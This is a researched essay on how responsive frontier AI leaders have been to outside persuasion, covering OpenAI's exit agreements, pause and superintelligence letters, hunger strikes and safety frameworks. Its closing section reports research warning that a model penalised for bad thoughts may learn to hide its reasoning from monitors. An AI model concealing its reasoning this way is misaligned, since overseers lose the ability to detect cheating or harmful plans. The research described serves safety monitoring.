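# How responsive frontier AI leaders have been to outside persuasion

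## What would show that an outsider changed an AI leader's decision?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023, many outsiders have tried to change what these companies do. Scientists have signed open letters, campaigners have protested outside offices, customers have cancelled subscriptions, families have sued, and governments have summoned chief executives to meetings. Some of the changes these outsiders wanted did happen, but it is harder to establish whether their efforts were the cause.

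Nearly all the public evidence concerns five American-owned companies, and a few people make the large decisions at each. Sam Altman runs OpenAI and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic. Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, where Sundar Pichai is chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls xAI. In principle, a board can overrule its chief executive, but when OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, he soon returned and much of the board resigned, according to the news site Vox. Chinese developers also train strong models, but few of their internal documents or disputes with critics become public, so little is known abroad about how their leaders respond to outside persuasion.

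An outsider is anyone without a vote or a management role in the company, such as a researcher, a campaigner, a user, a court or a government. Employees who petition their own managers are a separate case because the company needs them, even though they cannot make the decision. They also often take up complaints that began outside the company.

### Kinds of influence and sizes of response

Outsiders usually want the company to do or stop doing something specific, which is their "ask". They can use persuasion, giving reasons or evidence with no penalty attached. For example, a researcher shows that a safety test misses a dangerous behaviour, and the company fixes the test. They can also use pressure, which attaches a penalty to the decision, such as lost customers, bad press or departing staff. An official or a court may have legal power to block, order or punish a decision.

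Real cases mix reasons with pressure. A minister who explains a worry to a chief executive is offering reasons, but if the minister could later ban the product, the chief executive has a further motive to listen. The distinction still matters because it helps predict whether a change will last. A leader convinced by evidence has grounds to keep the new practice once the criticism stops, while one who gave in to bad press may gradually return to the old one.

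Responses also differ in size. A rough scale has four steps, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. A change in what leaders say, such as an apology, a speech or a signature on a statement.
2. A change in written policy, such as published safety rules, terms of use or the template for a staff agreement.
3. A change in a product or contract, as when a company withdraws a feature or ends a deal it has signed.
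4. A costly act, in which the company forgoes revenue or delays a model.

The scale measures how much the company gives up. It doesn't measure public benefit, since a small product fix can do more good than an expensive delay, but it helps in comparing requests. The six-month training pause requested in the March 2023 open letter is on the top step, where the leaders' standard reply, that rivals would carry on, is strongest.

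### Why credit is hard to assign

On 9 July 2026, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the Trump administration before releasing its newest models to the general public. Smillie (2026) points out in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* that he did not say what they were. Officials may have secured a new safeguard or only a reworded document, and OpenAI may have already planned some of the changes. Altman also had a reason to give officials generous credit, since doing so in public helps a company win their goodwill.

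This attribution problem can lead researchers to credit outsiders with too much influence or too little. A company may have planned the change before anyone asked, or may thank its critics in order to look responsive. It may also give in to pressure and hide it, because an open concession invites the next campaign. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, by the political economists Baron and Diermeier, models firms that act in advance and cultivate a reputation so that activists will target other firms. A firm with that aim has good reason to describe a concession as its own idea. It may also make concessions before any campaign starts, leaving no public dispute for a researcher to count.

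An outsider's influence is harder to show when the decision changes long after the request. In 2011 a shareholder group asked McDonald's to replace its foam cups, and the resolution failed. Within two years the company had started using paper cups in its American restaurants. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* presents this as one of the easy cases, where the link is direct, and adds that activists may get their way after years of apparent indifference.

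Four kinds of evidence help. Timing is the easiest to find. If a company kept a practice for years and ended it within days of its exposure, the exposure probably mattered. The company's own account is most credible where it embarrasses the company. Internal documents, which usually emerge through a leak or a lawsuit, can show what executives knew and when. Finally, the company can be compared with a rival that did not face the same pressure. If the rival made the same change in the same month, a common cause may explain both, although a scandal at one company can also lead its rivals to change.

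### What research on activists and companies has found

*Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (Baron, 2001) sets out a theory of "private politics", in which activists try to change a firm's practices directly instead of going through government. Activists have influence because the public may take their side. The paper distinguishes three motives a firm might have for doing what activists want. It may expect to profit, be acting altruistically, or be responding to a threat. An AI company could add the same safeguard to a model for any of these reasons, and an observer could not tell which from the safeguard alone.

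A later paper, Baron (2012), divided the activists by method. Confrontational activists demand a change and threaten a damaging campaign if the firm refuses. Cooperative activists use their expertise to find changes that would benefit the firm. This distinction is close to the one between pressure and persuasion. But these are formal models, so they don't show how often activists win.

In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), the sociologist Brayden King studied which companies conceded to boycotts, using a sample of boycotts that major American newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott drew a great deal of media attention, and the effect was stronger if the company's reputation had already declined.

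In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, King (2011) returned to boycotts from the same years to see what damage they did. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports that the study covered 133 boycotts and 177 target firms, with a concession in about 25 per cent of cases. It also reports that share prices fell by an average of half a per cent after a boycott was announced, and by 0.7 per cent for each day of national coverage. Highly admired firms attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as firms with no reputation ranking.

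The rate for all campaigns is presumably lower than one in four, because the sample contains only boycotts that reached the national press. "Concession" also covers a wide range of responses. When Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota in 2001 over an advertisement, the company withdrew it and announced a 35 per cent increase in its spending with minority businesses. When a Christian group boycotted Burger King in 1990 over the television programmes it sponsored, the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for traditional values. Burger King's response is a change in words on the four-step scale, while Toyota changed its advertising and promised money.

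More recent work suggests that the threat is to reputation and hardly at all to sales. Danye Wang and two colleagues tracked store visits and card payments at more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020, after news reports of poor environmental or social conduct. The typical loss was often less than one store visit a day, and traffic returned to normal within six weeks in almost every case, according to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (2026). Wang advises companies under attack to wait for it to pass. King came to a similar view as boycotts multiplied, telling the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that targets might do better to wait.

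Only some of this applies to AI developers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in 2024, so the daily fall in share price that King measured could not have alarmed their executives. Chatbot users can also switch to a rival in minutes, so they are less like supermarket shoppers with settled habits. But an AI company depends heavily on employees who are hard to replace, and bad publicity reaches those employees too.

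*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), the one survey of activism within the AI field itself, centres on that dependence. It covers only 2013 to 2019, well before ChatGPT was released. Belfield describes how 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in April 2018 against Project Maven, the company's AI contract with the US Defense Department. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The same spring, 50 signatories declared a boycott of KAIST, a Korean research university, over a suspected link to autonomous weapons, and the university soon clarified that it would not work on them.

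Belfield explained such wins in two ways. The first is that AI researchers are recognised experts, and experts tend to persuade when an issue is new and uncertain, when they have access to decision-makers, and when they arrive before the terms of the debate are settled. The second is that researchers had bargaining power, because employers were competing for a small pool of talent and paying specialists with little experience $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Hassabis had said in 2019 that the best thing researchers could do was "vote with their feet". In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of tech workers generally.

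The survey describes illustrative cases and doesn't count successes and failures. Employees also achieved most of its successes against companies, and they had more bargaining power than an outsider writing a letter. Belfield wrote that employees could be weakened by a growing supply of graduates and by the non-disclosure agreements that kept tech workers quiet even after they had left.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

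Four years later an agreement of that type caused a scandal. On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox the terms on which people left OpenAI (Piper 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*). Staff at technology start-ups take much of their pay as equity, a share in the company, and they regard it as theirs once it has "vested". OpenAI told leavers that they could lose vested equity, in some cases worth millions of dollars, unless they signed a promise, with no end date, never to criticise the company.

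OpenAI pressed departing employees hard to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, they had seven days to do so. After one man refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI switched to a different threat, saying he could not take part in future tender offers, which are occasional chances for shareholders in a private company to sell their shares for cash.

Zee News' *OpenAI Never Clawed Back Any Employee's Vested Equity* (2024) reproduces the post in which Altman replied on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. He also said that his team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month, and that any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him.

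On 22 May Vox published the documents. The same day Altman and the executives Jason Kwon and Brad Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the ban on criticism (NBC Los Angeles, 2024). It removed the clause from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the clause still applied where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

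Within six days, OpenAI had moved up three steps on the scale. Altman's post changed what the company said, the new paperwork changed its written policy, and releasing people who had already signed changed existing contracts.

The timing strongly suggests that the reporters prompted the change. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019, and OpenAI removed it within a week of the first article. But OpenAI claimed that it was already working on a fix. The documents cast doubt on any claim that Altman and Kwon didn't know about the terms. Altman had signed the incorporation papers of 10 April 2023, which gave OpenAI wide powers to take back equity, and Kwon had signed a separation letter that spelled out the threat. Their signatures don't prove that they read every clause, and neither document rules out that OpenAI was working on a fix in April 2024. However, Vox found an email from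 that spring in which a company representative was still insisting on the seven-day deadline.

The best clue may be that OpenAI expanded its offer within days. On 18 May, worried former employees could write to Altman, and by 23 May the company was writing to them itself. The leaked documents and a meeting full of unhappy staff came between those dates. OpenAI may well have been revising its template, but the press and the employees together seem to have made the release as broad and fast as it was.

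Anthropic is an imperfect comparison for OpenAI. Neel Nanda, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2022, confirmed that he too had signed a secret promise not to criticise his employer, in return for cash and with no threat to pay he had already earned. He asked to be released after a discussion of the practice began on the web forum LessWrong, and Anthropic agreed. Anthropic had faced far less coverage than OpenAI, but its managers had seen what happened there, so their decision does not show what OpenAI would have done without outside pressure.

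Piper's reporting worked as pressure. The argument against the clause had been available to OpenAI's executives since 2019, but in May 2024 ignoring it became more damaging. King found that companies are most likely to concede when they face heavy coverage and their reputation has just suffered, and OpenAI was in that position. Two leaders of its safety research had resigned that month, and the actress Scarlett Johansson had accused it of imitating her voice. People with legal power became involved only afterwards. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that in July whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to act against OpenAI's agreements. On 1 August Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman with concerns that the agreements might stop staff from reporting to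 regulators.

The request was also easy to grant. OpenAI said it had never carried out the threat, so dropping it cost no revenue, delayed no model and gave nothing to a competitor. The company gave up one way of keeping former staff quiet, but not every way. Vox noted that it had not committed to letting critics sell their shares, although a spokesperson said former employees had always been eligible to sell.

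In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power, over four years, to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Keeping that promise would cost more than dropping the exit terms, because the company needs computing power to train and sell its models. OpenAI disbanded the team in the same month that it dropped the exit terms, and Fortune (2024) reported that it had never delivered the computing power.

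## Did the calls to pause AI slow any company down?

Setting computing power aside for safety research is expensive for a frontier developer, and halting work on its next model would cost far more. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking for such a halt, dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) called on all AI labs to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and Kahn (2023) reported that they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly.

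Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes a narrow request, which left alone most AI research and every product already on sale and applied to "a very small pool of actors". The institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run to decide which models counted. It also believed that the companies would like a pause but felt they had to keep up with one another, so a public commitment from all of them would relieve the pressure on each. It cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent, where biologists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

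More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, when the press reported it. They included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's best-known scientists, had advised on the text. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* also listed DeepMind engineers among the signatories. The total had passed 30,000 by September, but the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta did not sign.

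### What the developers did next

Pichai declined within days to commit Google to a pause, Mollman reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (2023). Pichai called it "sort of a collective action problem" and guessed that the organisers had meant to start a conversation. *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reported other refusals. Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, thought the idea "not plausibly implementable". Even Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that spring to warn about the dangers of AI, objected that the research would happen in China if it didn't happen in America.

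The signatories asked for a pause only on models more powerful than GPT-4. Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2, both released in July 2023, were not, so they didn't break the terms. In practice the request applied mainly to OpenAI and Google. Google carried on, and by early June its new Google DeepMind division was developing Gemini to compete with GPT-4, The Decoder (2023) reported. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) describes Meta and Amazon moving resources into AI over the same months while OpenAI added new capabilities. The institute conceded in *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* that a pause "never materialized" and that the race had, if anything, intensified.

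Only OpenAI showed any sign that it might have held back. When Altman was asked about the letter at an MIT event on 13 April 2023, about two weeks after it became public, he complained that it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He also denied a claim in an earlier version of the letter that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, saying "We are not and won't for some time" (The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's CEO Says Company Isn't Training GPT-5 and 'Won't For Some Time'*).

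Altman said this to correct a mistake about OpenAI's existing plans, and he did not present those plans as a response to the letter. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 the previous August and had released it only a month before he spoke, so a gap before the next big training run was normal. He also had a technical reason to wait. That same week, according to Meyer (2023), he said that the era of giant models was ending and that developers would "make them better in other ways". OpenAI had not stopped work either. In The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, he mentions "other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues, which he thought the letter had left out.

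Altman didn't promise anything, since "some time" could mean a month or two years, and no outsider could check what OpenAI was training. The company may have met the letter's terms by accident for part of the six months, as GPT-5 did not come out until August 2025. But it gave up nothing, because it had no plans to start a training run then. At most, the letter prompted Altman to describe those plans in public.

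### What the signatories wanted

Musk signed the letter while he was setting up a competitor to OpenAI. He had registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the letter's date. In April he announced that he would build a chatbot, TruthGPT, and in July, before the proposed six-month pause would have ended, he introduced xAI to the public. He had wanted to put his view on record, but he told a conference in Paris in June, in remarks that Mollman quotes, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause".

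A pause on those terms would have barely affected xAI. It had no model near GPT-4's level, so it could have trained throughout the six months while OpenAI and Google paused. Musk had warned about AI for years and may have been sincere, but his rivals had an obvious reason to distrust the request.

Other signatories also expected the companies to refuse. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and more than a few doubted that it was realistic or even the right step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. They signed anyway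 because they agreed that development was moving too fast, and they wanted companies, regulators or the public to take notice.

The sample is small, and people with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves. Two interviewees disagreed about whether companies would slow down. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". He believed that they had slowed down, but admitted that nobody could know. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, thought that no group of researchers or ethicists would stop people who had a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans at almost any intellectual task. Google's work on Gemini fits Perilli's view better than Reiner's.

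Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, said he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause" (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). He said his main aim had been to make people feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down, because many feared being called scaremongers.

This may partly be hindsight. In March the institute had described its "central hope" as a pause in which the competing companies would coordinate on safety, although it had also written about building political will. By September, an organiser could call the letter a success only if the aim had been a conversation rather than a pause. In either case, few supporters of the demand had expected the companies to meet it. Pichai's guess in March was close to what Tegmark said in September.

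### The sentence that the leaders signed

On 30 May 2023 another American non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed this one, and so did Hinton and Bengio. Musk did not, and the organisers pointed out in their press release that nobody from Meta had either (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). Meta's absentees included its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who had shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

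The organisers had made the statement easy to sign. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* quotes their explanation that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement could help. Meyer reports a further reason from Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, who said that with a longer text "people might object to small details". The statement contained no instruction to any company and no deadline. Meyer suspected that this was a large part of its appeal to the leaders, because it advertised the power of their technology and left their future options open. Altman had criticised the March letter for its lack of technical detail, but two months later he signed a statement that had none, so it seems unlikely that vagueness was his main objection to the pause.

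No developer announced a delay or cancelled a training run because of the statement. Five weeks after it, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and promised the team computing power that the company never delivered. This is the best candidate for a decision prompted by the statement, but nothing public connects the two, and OpenAI's own researchers led the team.

The warnings that AI leaders signed did give campaigners something to quote, and made it harder for those leaders to dismiss critics who believed in the danger. In 2025 Denys Sheremet, a protester outside Google DeepMind's London office, told passers-by that Hassabis had signed a warning about extinction.

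### The call for a ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute issued another call on 22 October 2025, this time about superintelligence, which Fortune (2025) defined as a hypothetical technology that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and keep control.

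Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time of the newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Eight Nobel laureates signed, and the scientists included Hinton, Bengio and Russell. The political signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The institute also had a tie to the industry, since its co-founder Jaan Tallinn had been an early investor in DeepMind, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025).

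Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Musk did not sign, though some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but none of them supported this text, which addressed the same kind of danger and included a ban.

They could have had respectable reasons. The statement had no end date and did not specify who would decide when scientists agreed or when the public was on board. But the ban would also have prohibited something companies were openly trying to build. Meta had named a division Superintelligence Labs. Three months after the statement, the division had delivered its first models for use inside the company, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

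### The hunger strikes and the answer at Davos

A few weeks before the superintelligence statement, three men had gone on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter began his in early September 2025 outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. On the ninth day he told Futurism that his goal was "to either stop work, or receive an explanation," which he wanted Amodei to give him in person.

Michaël Trazzi followed within days, outside Google DeepMind in London, and Sheremet joined him. Trazzi asked Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would halt the development of frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Even some sympathisers noted that this conditional pledge would require little of DeepMind, because its rivals were unlikely to agree unless a government made them.

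Trazzi ended his hunger strike on 11 September after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat, The SF Standard (2025) reported. Sheremet and Reichstadter continued. Trazzi later described support from DeepMind employees, but neither Hassabis nor Amodei publicly answered the strikers while the protests lasted. Talking to Reichstadter would not have reduced Anthropic's revenue, but it might have encouraged others to starve themselves for a meeting, and he had already inspired one imitator.

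Hassabis gave a partial answer four months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. The Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing to pause, and he replied, "I think so." He then described his long-held hope for an international centre, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, where the best scientists would complete the final steps to AGI together. He also said that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West was "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

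Stop The AI Race (2026), which organised the strike, claimed credit, writing that "public pressure works." The group was now taking the same demand to Altman, Musk and Amodei with a march through San Francisco. PauseAI (2026), a separate campaign, also cited Hassabis's answer when it marched in London.

The best evidence that protesters did not persuade Hassabis to consider a pause is a 2022 recording, made more than three years before anyone went on hunger strike outside his office. In *DeepMind: The Podcast*, the mathematician Hannah Fry asked him whether DeepMind had a responsibility to "hit pause" at any point. "Potentially," he said. He thought it might be best to stop as AGI came closer and bring in top scientists to prove mathematically what the systems could and could not do.

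Amodei faced a hunger striker with a different demand, and he took a similar position to Hassabis in the same week. In the World Economic Forum transcript of their joint session, Hassabis favours a "slightly slower pace" if others would coordinate, and Amodei wishes they had the five to ten years that Hassabis expected AGI to take. When the chair suggested that he could just slow down, Amodei answered that he couldn't while "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace. If America stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that they could work it out. In another interview that week, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), Hassabis said it "may be a good thing" if shortages of parts held the industry back. Both men seem to have been responding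 to the speed of the technology and the state of the competition, and neither mentioned the strikes.

Chang's question to Hassabis included nearly the same condition that Trazzi had written in September. She may have taken it from the campaign, but she could just as easily have thought of it herself. If the strike did prompt her question, it led Hassabis to make a clearer statement than he might have otherwise.

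At most, Hassabis had slightly changed what he said, and he still had not agreed to what Trazzi asked for. He said he would advocate a general pause, which is weaker than committing DeepMind to stop, and he said nothing about the independent auditors whom Stop The AI Race wants to check compliance. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes the writer Robert Wright, who called the promise to advocate a pause "a pretty easy thing to say" because nobody expected the other companies to agree soon.

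### Did the letters move governments?

The letters have a better record of influencing politicians and the public. Within days of the pause letter, the United Nations agency UNESCO cited it in urging governments to adopt the agency's principles on AI ethics. Tegmark credited the letter with the "hearings in the Senate" that followed, and with making politicians comfortable asking questions about the technology. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* credits it with helping to make deep fears about AI normal to express. In the six months after the letter, the White House obtained safety commitments from technology companies and Britain began preparing an international summit on frontier AI.

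The extinction statement had a more specific effect. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, raised the risk of extinction from AI in her annual State of the Union speech, as the Future of Life Institute noted with satisfaction. The Center for AI Safety's statement had made such language respectable that May. Politicians of her rank had rarely spoken of AI in those terms before 2023.

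The effects of the letters are hard to separate from those of the products that provoked them. When the pause letter appeared, ChatGPT had been public for four months and GPT-4 had just been released. Millions of people were seeing for themselves what the systems could do, which could have alarmed voters and officials without any letter. Some of the regulation was also already under way, as the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021. In the same week as the pause letter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group in Washington, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, said the momentum for action went far beyond its own efforts.

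Some critics thought the letters had done harm. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of Inflection AI, told Axios that the pause letter was "virtue signaling" and that its writers had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Hoffman had a company to protect, but the poor reception from Altman, Pichai and Gomez gives his point some support. The linguist Emily Bender objected to the extinction statement because she thought talk of a machine takeover drew attention away from the harm that companies were already doing.

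The letters probably made officials more willing to discuss extreme risks, and may have brought some meetings forward. In 2023 those officials obtained a set of voluntary commitments from the companies. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the pause letter, dismissed the commitments as "not nearly up to the task". By September 2023 he was hoping that the British summit and American legislation would slow AI. Alan Winfield, one of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, had said in the spring: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." In July 2026, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta called for a plan to slow AI down and asked the US government to help build it, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

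## What have researchers persuaded the companies to adopt?

Researchers have also proposed measures to the companies that are narrower than a pause, such as tests or written rules, and the companies have adopted several of them. Researchers had already influenced the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI before those companies existed.

### What the founders took from Bostrom and Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom did the most to spread the idea that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, had been making the case since the early 2000s and co-founded a research institute to work on the problem. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the argument to a much wider audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

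Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he called the book the best thing he had seen on the topic. In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", which Yudkowsky had not wanted to do, by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

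Yudkowsky's contribution to Hassabis's work is easier to see in DeepMind's funding than in Hassabis's own words. In 2010 Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and through it they met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor. Hassabis had been interested in AI since he was a teenage games designer, so he hardly needed Yudkowsky to persuade him to build it.

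Some critics say that these warnings drew founders into building AI but did not restrain them. The best evidence is an email that Altman sent Musk in May 2015, made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Bostrom had warned that competing teams would be tempted to skimp on safety. Altman and Musk accepted his view of the danger, but they added another competitor when they launched OpenAI in December 2015.

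The charge is weaker as an explanation of the whole industry, because Google was already investing heavily in AI by 2014 and Altman's tweet was partly a joke at a critic's expense. The warnings also led to some restraints. DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of selling to Google in 2014. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and its 2018 charter promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. But as far as outsiders can tell, neither arrangement ever held back a model.

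### Rules that say when to stop

The most widely adopted proposal from researchers is the safety framework, a developer's published rules for which safeguards it needs at each level of model capability. The idea came largely from ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became the independent evaluator METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposes that a developer name the capabilities that would make it unsafe to continue, state the protections it would need, test for early warning signs, be prepared to pause if its protections fall behind, and let outsiders check that it is keeping its commitments.

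In one example, if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer would have to block that help before releasing the model, even to its own staff. It would also need security good enough to stop anyone stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Without that security, it would have to hold off developing more models with the same ability.

This was a much easier request than the one in the pause letter six months earlier. METR expected it to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because work would stop only if the tests found something. Even then, a developer could in some scenarios continue if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous, had tried everything else, and told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. But METR wrote that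 voluntary commitments would not adequately contain the risks, and a month later it edited the page because readers feared it would look like a substitute for regulation.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired it. ARC Evals publicly explained the concept a week later. The policy sorted models into safety levels loosely based on American rules for handling dangerous germs. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, Anthropic said that perhaps the policy's most notable feature was its promise to pause scaling or delay new models whenever the company's safety procedures could not keep up.

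Anthropic had to change little when it made the promise. It assured customers that the policy would not "alter current uses of Claude" and placed its existing models at the second level, which required only measures it was already taking. It had not yet written the rules for the fourth level.

OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its own framework in May 2024. Meta and xAI published theirs in early 2025, after governments had gotten companies to promise to write them, so researchers cannot take all the credit for the later ones.

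They also had ties to Anthropic. METR credits much of the intellectual content to Paul Christiano, who had worked with Dario Amodei at OpenAI and was one of the first trustees of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. It also thanks Holden Karnofsky for help with the framing. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. The case shows that good arguments can change a company's written policy when they come from people its leaders already trust. It is much weaker evidence about whether a researcher without those connections could do the same.

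The companies were slowest to accept the parts of the proposal that would have bound them. Each one wrote its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had reached them. Some safety researchers complained that Anthropic's policy did not strictly require a pause and doubted that the company would ever pause. Anthropic's board could also change the policy after consulting the trust, and the company rewrote it in 2026.

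### Protection for testers and for staff who speak out

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre of MIT and other researchers without such connections asked AI companies to protect people who test their models independently. To find out whether a chatbot will give dangerous advice, a tester has to try to make it do so, and the companies' terms of use often prohibited that. A company could suspend the tester's account or, in theory, sue. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking companies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith research or close researchers' accounts for it.

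Afterwards, the companies mostly expanded programmes that they controlled. In August 2024, for example, Anthropic invited selected testers to attack its safeguards and offered up to $15,000 for a method that reliably defeated them. Such schemes find real faults, but the company picks the testers and the targets. The signatories had wanted protection for people working without a company's invitation. Longpre and many of the same researchers were still asking for that protection a year later, in a paper on how outsiders should report flaws in AI systems.

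Thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI gave up its exit agreements. They asked companies to stop using contracts to silence criticism about risk, to support a culture of open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Their most ambitious request was that companies not punish staff who went public with confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

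The companies partly granted the first two requests within about four months. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on how employees could raise concerns. Anthropic revised its safety framework the same month, promising to provide an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the framework and to avoid contracts that would discourage staff from voicing safety concerns in public. Neither company gave employees a general right to disclose confidential information. A later California law protects staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, which is narrower than a right to tell the public.

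### Keeping the models' reasoning readable

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. People or other programs can read this text for signs that the model is cheating or planning something harmful. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and more than 30 colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers could easily lose this ability to monitor models. A model penalised for bad thoughts during training may learn to hide them instead of dropping them. Future models might also reason in numbers that nobody can read.

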